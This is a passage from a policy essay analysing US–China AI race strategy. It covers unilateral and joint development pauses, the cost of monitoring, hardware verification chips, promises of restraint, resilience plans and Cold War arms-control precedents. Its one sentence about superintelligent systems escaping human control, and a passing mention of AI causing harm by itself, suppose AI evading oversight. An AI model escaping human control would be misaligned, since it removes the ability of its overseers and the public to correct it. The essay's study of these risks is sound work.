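Gan's model assumes the 12 months rather than deriving them. The figure comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan worked backwards from it to conclude that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. It also implies that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which seems low for China, given its large AI industry. A follower that was six months behind but kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

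A leader can also slow down without stopping. The follower never overtakes it as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader in the example slowed from 1 unit a month to 0.5, its lead would shrink and level off at 2.25 units. It could then stop completely for only about seven months before losing its lead, so a long slowdown shortens the pause it could take later.

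### How much safer is a lone pause?

Gan's model gives the following chances of a global catastrophe. Countries that pause continue their safety research.

| What the two countries do | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
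| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the danger ends when one country finishes, a year-long pause by the leader alone removes most of the risk. If the rival also agrees to pause for that year, the risk falls by only another two points. The pause comes at the start of the takeoff, when systems are still much less dangerous than they will become, so a follower that spends the year catching up does limited harm. The leader then restarts with four times the computing power and finishes first. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a pause of two years or more, whereas a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

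A state that steps back alone could lose its lead for a while and still win the race. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited alone for 36 months would still finish first, in month 39.6, because the follower progresses so slowly once it has nobody to learn from. A stronger rival might progress faster, and it might use even a temporary lead to do harm.

The leader also has to use the year well. By Gan's formulas, a leader that moves all its research computing into safety learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual. After 12 months, the danger at any level of capability is roughly a tenth of what it was. If the leader instead gives the computing power to its customers and does no dedicated safety research, a 12-month pause lowers the global risk only from 80% to 71%.

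The figures in the middle column depend on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps through some defensive intervention. Gan is clear that this is an assumption, not a result of the model. It's also awkward for anyone who hopes a pause will reassure the rival, because a country able to shut down or control a rival's AI programme would have the kind of power the rival fears. If the winner can't or won't intervene, the follower goes through the most dangerous stage with less safety knowledge than the leader, and a lone pause hardly helps.

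Sharing safety research would greatly reduce the risk after a lone pause. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall from 94% to 47%. The same sharing during a full-speed race would lower the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the leader would have much less to share. A state that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research, even if it keeps its other research secret.

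Gan describes these results as a scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the follower's six-month lag come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan lengthens the takeoff to 36 months, a race leads to catastrophe 87% of the time and the best lone pause does so 49% of the time, assuming the danger ends with the first finisher. A lone pause still helps a good deal, but much less than in the main scenario.

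### Rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

A government may prefer to regulate its own developers rather than stop them. Gan tests several such rules against a follower that keeps racing, and again assumes that the danger ends when one country finishes. In the table, the smallest margin is how long the leader could stop at its most vulnerable moment before the follower caught up.

| Rule for the leader | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Smallest margin |
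|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Raise safety research to 25% of computing, at customers' expense | 57% | 41% | 16% | 9.9 months |
| Cut capability research to 5% and raise safety research to 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |
| Make researchers use an older model | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |
| Cap the monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |

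When the leader has a rival, capping the hazard or making researchers use an older model leaves the world less safe than no rule at all. Without a rival, the first rule would lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the second would lower it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when systems are powerful and every month is dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so the world has two very dangerous programmes at once.

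Low, fixed limits on capability research avoid this problem by spreading the delay over the whole takeoff. Taking computing power from customers for safety research reduces revenue but doesn't slow the leader, so it doesn't let the rival catch up. However, this reallocation achieves almost nothing if the follower still poses a danger after the leader finishes, because the risk is then 99% either way.

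The leader can also try to lengthen its lead so that it can pause for longer. If better security halved diffusion, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the global risk would fall from 29% to 18%. If restrictions on chips cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a pause of 13.5 months would reduce the risk to 24%. These measures may make a pause safer, but if an American pause came with tighter chip controls, Beijing would hardly see it as a step back.

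### How would the rival read a pause?

In Gan's model, the follower races no matter what the leader does. A real government would try to work out why the leader had stopped, and its best response could be either to stop as well or to take advantage.

If American developers paused, Beijing might conclude that they had seen something that frightened them. A pause costs a lot of money, so it would be more convincing evidence of danger than a speech. But Beijing might instead think that the Americans had run into technical trouble or given in to pressure at home. It would then have a reason to speed up, and perhaps to press harder in other disputes.

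The rival could also suspect a trick. In Gan's scenario, the pausing leader keeps adding chips and does much more safety research than before. From a satellite, this would look the same as a secret sprint. Even if the pause is genuine, the leader can restart with twice its earlier research capacity.

Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American projects are secure enough to stop it from tracking their technical work. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could probably tell a real pause from a fake one. Better security would slow diffusion, but it would also make the leader's pause harder to believe.

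A state with a comfortable lead has a good case for pausing alone. A pause gives it time for safety research when waiting is least dangerous, and doesn't depend on the rival's goodwill. The main argument against it is that nobody knows how long the lead is. If a state paused for 12 months because it expected its lead to last that long, but its rival could catch up in 4.4 months, it would be behind for most of the year. Shorter pauses, renewed only if the rival still seems far enough behind, would limit the damage from such a mistake.

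### Can a leader promise not to abuse its lead?

A state that is unwilling to slow down can still promise what Patell and Guest call restraint, which rules out "trampling" another country, meaning threatening its survival. For its adversaries to believe this promise, the United States would have to convince them either that it does not want to trample them or that, once it had the advantage, it would be unable to do so or would gain nothing from it.

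Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. One is that AI could change the balance of power so much that present behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour. A financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The other is that governments change. Officials who sincerely promise restraint may leave office, or find dominance more appealing as it becomes attainable.

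To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a preventive war would lower each side's payoff by 10. Dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and Beijing doesn't know which kind it faces.

Washington cannot prove its goodwill by spending a large sum up front. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it is also buying the chance to dominate. Any sum that is too high for the aggressive government is therefore too high for the restrained one as well. Spending up front can work when a state wants to show that it is willing to fight, because a resolute state will pay more than a bluffing one.

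A penalty that Washington suffers only if it breaks its promise can work if it is at least 50. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so Beijing still wouldn't know which one it faced, but it would know that neither would gain by trampling it. A penalty that large is hard to find. A broken promise damages a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for successfully betraying an adversary, and a dominant country could safely ignore foreign opinion.

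### Why doubt makes the promise easier to believe

A promise not to trample a rival doesn't have to be perfectly credible to prevent an attack, because war would harm the rival too. Suppose that war would do Beijing 10 units of harm, and that being trampled by an aggressive superpower would do it 100. If Beijing is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it does better to attack only if it sees more than a 10% chance that an American government will use that advantage to trample it. This threshold is the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled.

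Beijing is unlikely to be so sure. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can produce such an advantage and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. The danger is then a quarter as large, and Beijing is better off waiting unless it thinks Washington is more than 40% likely to abuse the advantage. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty realistic. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical about large language models than their American counterparts. And if Beijing expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then.

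The same calculation implies a limit that Patell and Guest don't discuss. If Beijing could stop the American project through covert sabotage at a loss to itself of only 1, the 40% threshold would fall to 4%. Promises of restraint may therefore have to be much better to prevent sabotage than to prevent a war.

### Measures that could back the promise

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, none of which would be enough alone. The government could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Training doesn't always produce the specified behaviour, and someone with access to the model itself can cheaply undo a refusal to help. The specification would therefore be more a sign of good intentions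 than a guarantee.

Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The law would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action would need separate rules, because a president can now limit notice of it to eight members of Congress and sometimes delay that notice.

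The measures would also have to reassure the rival about private companies, which do most AI development. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

Stronger guarantees would physically restrict what the United States could do, or make sure that it paid for breaking its word.

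| Measure | How it would work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep American AI chips in another country | The US uses them remotely, and the host seizes or destroys them if the US tramples a rival | The chips may be worth less than dominance, or the US may take them back by force |
| Build weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The US can't use them for a first strike | Either side may deceive the sensors, and the US may have other weapons |
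| Disable key American systems automatically after a first strike | The US loses data centres, weapons or financial networks | A rival may fake the evidence, or the US may build replacements without the mechanism |

The automatic penalty has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these stronger constraints today, and they aren't sure it should.

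Building AI that can't help with trampling would be harder still. Inspectors would have to check that the known systems lacked the ability and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless-looking system might help invent a new weapon or build a more dangerous successor.

Some measures meant to reassure a rival could alarm it. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through "special access programs", and one proposal is to guarantee more congressional oversight of any that produce AI-derived weapons. Beijing might welcome the oversight, or it might take the new rule as a sign that such weapons were coming. It could also see a promise of restraint as weakness. Patell and Guest warn that once the United States can make binding promises about AI, adversaries may try to coerce it into making unreasonable ones.

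The best argument for promising restraint is that it might prevent a war without slowing American development. Patell and Guest reject the complaint that such a promise would be a gift to adversaries, since the United States would also suffer terribly in a war with a major power. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximise its chance of winning. But a promise about how a government would use AI offers no protection if the government can't control the AI. The promise might even speed up dangerous development, because the rival would no longer be threatening to interfere.

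### Surviving the rival's lead

A state that could survive losing the race has less reason to take risks to win it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however the race turns out, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's military uses of AI. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they do not aim to limit the pace of AI progress.

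Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a similar plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. That part needs both countries, but the United States could do the rest alone. It would gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by strengthening its cybersecurity, protecting its infrastructure better, and practising how to keep essential services running when systems fail.

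Mazarr thinks supporters of MAIM have misunderstood nuclear deterrence, which worked because each superpower could retaliate after being hit. A state that can absorb an AI-enabled attack and still respond gives its rival little reason to try one, and has less need to act on every alarming report about the rival's progress.

In the stag hunt discussed earlier, a state had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If resilience raised the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 2, the state would need to be just over half sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same improvement would not change either state's choice, because each would still do better to race.

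A little evidence suggests that expectations about the winner's advantage affect decisions in this way. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy exercise in which participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Their views of the first mover's advantage affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. Participants in an exercise aren't heads of government, but the result fits the idea that a country with less to fear from coming second would take fewer risks.

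Resilience would be useful even if no rival ever attacked. Mazarr expects the more immediate dangers to come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that cause harm by themselves. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explores scenarios in which accidents are a normal part of using AI, and even a modest advantage in resilience can grow into a decisive competitive advantage. A government could therefore justify much of its spending on resilience without referring to China.

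### Shelter or preparation for an attack?

How a rival interprets resilience probably depends on what the state protects. Submarines that can survive a surprise attack let a country retaliate but don't stop its rival from doing the same. Protecting cities and industry is more ambiguous, because a country that expects to survive retaliation has less to lose by striking first. This concern was part of the reason for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

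Sechser's bargaining model shows why the rival might worry. If war would harm the coercer half as much as in the original example, the coercer makes the risky demand whenever the chance of a tough target is below 57%, instead of 50%. So by reducing the harm from war, resilience can make a state bolder even if its leaders see it as purely defensive.

Data centres are a particularly difficult case. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry so that no single attack could disable it, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave data centres unfortified. Beijing might reasonably ask why an American project needed so much protection if it was only commercial. Hidden data centres would also make any later agreement harder to check. Backup power for hospitals and better software security would raise far less suspicion.

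Mazarr is confident in resilience because he expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly, through many small advances in different fields. No single breakthrough would then let one country disarm another, and defenders would have time to adapt. He thinks officials in Washington and Beijing currently see the race in roughly this way. But he concedes that leaders who come to expect a sudden, decisive advantage may act on that belief even if it is wrong. If they are right, stronger infrastructure and dispersed data centres may not be enough.

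Building resilience also doesn't slow AI development. Mazarr wants the United States to keep up with its rivals, and the Rideout strategy doesn't try to slow anyone down. Both approaches could make governments more willing to slow down, but neither would be likely to stop a superintelligent system that had escaped human control.

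## What does an agreement add, and how long can it hold?

A leading country that pauses alone can hold the pause only while it stays ahead, but a joint pause can last longer because neither country loses ground to the other.

An agreement also reduces the risk that one side's caution emboldens the other. A rival that has accepted the same limits can't respond to restraint by speeding up its AI development, but it can still demand more on trade or Taiwan, which a pause in AI development doesn't cover. A government that asks for an agreement may reveal how much it fears the race, which its rival could exploit in the negotiations.

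Both countries may prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each may still be tempted to cheat in secret. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that deters cheating and that both are willing to accept.

### What would keep both sides honest?

Gan adds an agreement to the previous section's model of a leader and a follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or to develop AI secretly. If the monitors catch one country in time, the other can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

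In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, before any deduction for monitoring.

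| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the monitors catch it and its rival restarts. The rival's threat to restart is credible because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. If the chance of getting caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement.

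The cost of this monitoring depends on the response window, w, measured in months. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would detect a secret programme. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw). To deter cheating, this chance must be no more than 68%, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, so the minimum cost of deterring cheating is about 10.3/w for each country, or 0.86 with a 12-month window.

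Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. Cooperation is therefore possible only if monitoring that makes cheating unattractive costs each country no more than 1.5. With a 12-month window, this monitoring costs 0.86, so the condition holds.

Monitoring that deters cheating may still be poor at catching it. In this example, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The model depends on governments calculating as Gan assumes, and one that overrated its ability to hide might cheat.

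Monitoring can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but each country still does better to race if it expects the other to. At the minimum level of monitoring, the slightest doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. With about 40% more monitoring, at a cost of 1.2, a country would need to be only 52% sure that its rival was complying for compliance to be the better choice.

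### Why does the response window shrink?

A pause stops the training of more capable systems, but in Gan's model both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later in the pause a follower starts a secret programme, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up with the leader. The response window therefore shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

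| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of the monitoring needed | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Monitors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would be better off racing than paying for the monitoring.

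A fixed deadline for detecting violations would become too long over time. A one-year deadline would be just about short enough at the start, but a follower that broke out at month 12 could catch up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who detected the breakout after ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late. Gan suggests tightening the deadline over time or planning an earlier restart.

The date at which cooperation fails is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

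| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |

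Gan assumes that the countries plan to pause for 36 months. The model stops at month 31.8 because a follower then no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the agreement game, which makes cheating less tempting and gives each country more reason to pay for monitoring. The agreement lasts longer than it would without the research if checking that research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

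### What if the rivals are closely matched?

These examples assume that the follower has less computing power than the leader. A follower with equal computing power, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would agree to pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

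If the two countries also have equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead immediately. The response window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation is possible until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough. These results may be more relevant than the main example if the United States and China are only months apart, as Wildeford and Delaney think.

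A greater fear of catastrophe can make an agreement harder to enforce. The 40% risk in the game is much lower than the 80% that Gan's simulation gives for a race. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would rather let a cheating follower get ahead than restart the race. The follower would therefore not believe a threat to restart, and no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause would eventually reduce the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable. On these assumptions, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, so the countries would have to get through the first six months without effective deterrence.

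The dates also depend on treating a temporary lead as valuable in itself. If only finishing first mattered, the breakout in the main example wouldn't be decisive, because Gan's leader could wait three years and still finish first.

### Could a pause last five years?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

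During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited facilities, and research would be open to scrutiny. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that would let each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other is cutting corners. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

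Five years is far longer than any agreement in Gan's examples. Even when Gan assumes slower AI progress, a planned pause of six years and matching safety research, cooperation is possible only until month 27.8. Plan A also pauses at a much higher level of capability than Gan's agreement does. In the model, research at that level is ten times as productive for the same computing power, so a secret programme might advance very quickly.

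Plan A has advantages that the model leaves out. Its agreement begins six years before the pause, which gives inspectors time to learn what works and perhaps make monitoring cheaper. The countries could also renegotiate, and the prospect of future cooperation might discourage cheating.

The most direct solution would be to limit chips as well as training. In Gan's model the window shrinks because computing power grows, so if the countries froze their stocks of chips, a breakout in the fifth year would take as long as one in the first month. But companies would lose the extra computing power they wanted for ordinary services, and better algorithms might still make existing chips more useful for a secret programme. Gan's dates suggest that monitoring good enough for the first year may not be good enough for the fifth, but they depend on invented payoffs and can't show that a five-year pause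 would fail.

### Can inspectors check without learning too much?

Monitoring takes money and effort, and inspectors may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

AI makes this problem worse in at least two ways. A rival can copy an algorithm much more easily than a missile, so an inspection that reveals research methods could help the follower catch up. A list of a country's data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. In Gan's example, an agreement could not start if the harm to each country from such exposure equalled about three quarters of the cost of the inspections.

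Monitoring might expose fewer of a country's secrets if its chips could prove how it had used them. In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. For example, it might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the code.

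Each country would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough, because chip companies rush products to market and their customers can't easily judge security. A government might also suspect a hidden back door. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

The countries could design a new processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each chip could carry two processors, one from each side, and shut down if their outputs didn't match. Each side could also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make the casing hard to break into. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication would be affordable if it raised the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of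 the price of a chip.

Inspectors would still have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, staff from each side, sealed shipments and detailed tests of perhaps one chip in a thousand. At that rate, a country that slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production would have a 63% chance of getting caught. With 100, the chance would be about 10%. These checks may be enough to stop a country from assembling a large secret data centre, but a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

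Chips without the processor are a bigger problem for a pause. A country could make them secretly or stockpile them before the agreement began. In Gan's analysis, the follower does its own research with the equivalent of 1.7% of the leader's computing power, so a fairly small hidden stock of chips could support the breakout that the monitoring is meant to deter. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, and they expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations too.

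Secure hardware could make inspections of AI laboratories less intrusive, but it would shift some of the inspection to the chip industry. Governments might find this easier to accept, since inspectors would learn less about a country's latest AI models from a chip factory. If secure hardware halved the total cost of monitoring, cooperation in Gan's main example could last until month 31.8. But the hardware would have to be widely installed before the pause, and governments that wait for a crisis may not have time to build it.

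### Would the leader share what it knows?

A follower may refuse to stop if the agreement leaves it permanently behind. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

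Neither side could trust a deal in which the leader simply paid the follower to stay out of the race. Suppose the follower is two years behind and could not hope to win if it fell three years behind. If the leader paid in installments, the follower would be three years behind after one year, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A follower that saw this coming would refuse. If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and race anyway.

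When the leader shares discoveries instead, the follower stays close enough to rejoin the race if the sharing stops. This gives the leader a lasting reason to keep to the agreement. The countries also avoid doing the same research twice, and the follower gets technology that the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular discoveries on a schedule.

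Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to make concessions. One that is very close presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

They also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. A leader often can't sell products based on a discovery without revealing that it has made the discovery, so secrecy would cost it money. This reasoning is weaker for a military system or for a company that uses its best AI only for AI research.

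This bargain conflicts with Gan's result. Sharing keeps the follower close enough to punish a leader that cheats, but it also gives the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. The leader could reduce the problem by sharing safety methods or medical uses of AI while keeping secret the techniques that make models more capable. But sharing knowledge that is less useful for racing also does less to keep the follower's threat credible.

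### Can pressure bring a rival to the table?

Eric Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that a government can use pressure to move its rival towards an arrangement that benefits both. He imagines an agreement that redirects AI development towards defence, so that each country is secure but neither can dominate the other. In his illustrative payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while a country that dominates gets 100 and its victim loses 100. If both seek domination, either might win or lose everything.

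These numbers still give each country a small reason to cheat, because 100 is more than 95, but it would take very little monitoring to remove it. If getting caught in time led back to a race that each side had an even chance of winning, worth zero on average, a 5% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter cheating. Drexler thinks the material benefits of advanced AI would be so great that domination would add little to them. He concedes that this may undervalue the satisfaction some governments would take in crushing an enemy or recovering territory.

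Drexler sees ignorance, institutional habit and distrust as the main obstacles to cooperation. Governments don't consider mutual security because they don't think it is technically possible, so each assumes it must compete or submit. He wants the side that first sees the opportunity to cooperate to press the other with open analysis, diplomacy and evidence of the dangers of continuing to compete.

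He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish a rival, and the rival may not believe it because carrying it out would often hurt the threatener too. A warning describes what would happen anyway. Washington could tell Beijing that an uncontrolled race might destroy both countries without promising to do anything to make that happen. Such a warning gives Beijing a reason to be careful and doesn't depend on American resolve, though Beijing might conclude that Washington is frightened and hold out for better terms.

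Drexler thinks that if a rival understands that mutual security is possible and still refuses it, the refusal suggests hostile intent, and stronger military preparations would be a natural response. But a government can't see what its rival understands. Beijing might refuse because it doubts the defensive technology would work or suspects the proposal would lock in an American lead. If Washington took the refusal as proof of hostility and armed faster, the attempt to force cooperation would intensify the race.

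### What came of the talks in 2026?

The United States and China used very similar words to announce their September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In its version, the United States used the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November.

The Chinese version called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November. China's commerce ministry had announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

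On the American side, Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported, but warned against illusions about the countries' differences. After the meeting he described an agreement on military decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

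The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting was broader and less specific about military uses. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which covers much more than AI.

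These talks are still far from the agreements in Gan's model. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but a government secretly breaking a pause would be very unlikely to report itself. Exchanging methods for testing models may be more useful in the long run, because the two countries would need common tests before they could verify each other's safety research.

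Chips remain a source of conflict. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In Gan's model, such restrictions make an agreement easier to enforce because they slow a follower's breakout. Beijing may see them as a reason not to sign one, since it would be agreeing to stop while Washington kept working to hold it back. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

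## What has happened when rivals stepped back, alone or together?

Models of an AI race rest on guesses about how a rival would react to restraint. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back several times, sometimes alone and sometimes together, and historians can see what each side did after the other held back. It is harder to establish why, because nobody can observe what that side would have done without the other's restraint.

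### Small steps that invite a reply

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile states to back down without first negotiating a treaty. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces that it wants to lower tension and takes a small conciliatory step, while keeping its ability to retaliate. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the hoped-for result as a race to reduce tension. If the rival doesn't respond, the first state can reverse its step without seriously harming its security.

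*Unilateral Initiatives*, an early essay on such steps, points out that an arms race is itself a series of unilateral acts. Washington and Moscow built more missiles without any agreement to do so, each because it had learned, or suspected, that the other was doing the same. The process may not reverse as easily. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is arming wastes money, but one that wrongly thinks its rival is disarming may put itself in danger, so governments have reason to demand better evidence of restraint than of a build-up.

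GRIT also involves a trade-off, because being easy to reverse makes a step safe to take but not very convincing. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) advise states that want a rival to follow to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse. A long series of small steps might also persuade a rival that is patient enough to watch it.

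Psychologists have tested parts of the idea in laboratory games. In one experiment, people could penalise an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. The opponent retaliated to a set degree, then began making honest promises to cooperate. People whose penalties had been matched equally cooperated more at first than people who had faced heavier or lighter retaliation. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent never punished anyone who took advantage of its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

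The fading supports Osgood's advice to stay able to retaliate, but the rest of the result is ambiguous. The players also had only points at stake and didn't have to persuade generals or allies.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union also refrained, and that summer the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Washington and Moscow also made matching cuts in defence budgets, in the production of material for nuclear weapons and in the troops facing each other in Central Europe. According to the website Russia Matters, the two governments discussed the steps informally beforehand but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,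 called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named the episode "the Kennedy experiment". Although it looks like a success for GRIT, the Soviet replies could have had other causes. The missile crisis had frightened both governments. Kennedy announced in the same speech that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the treaty was not simply an answer to his halt. The treaty was also easy to accept because it allowed underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

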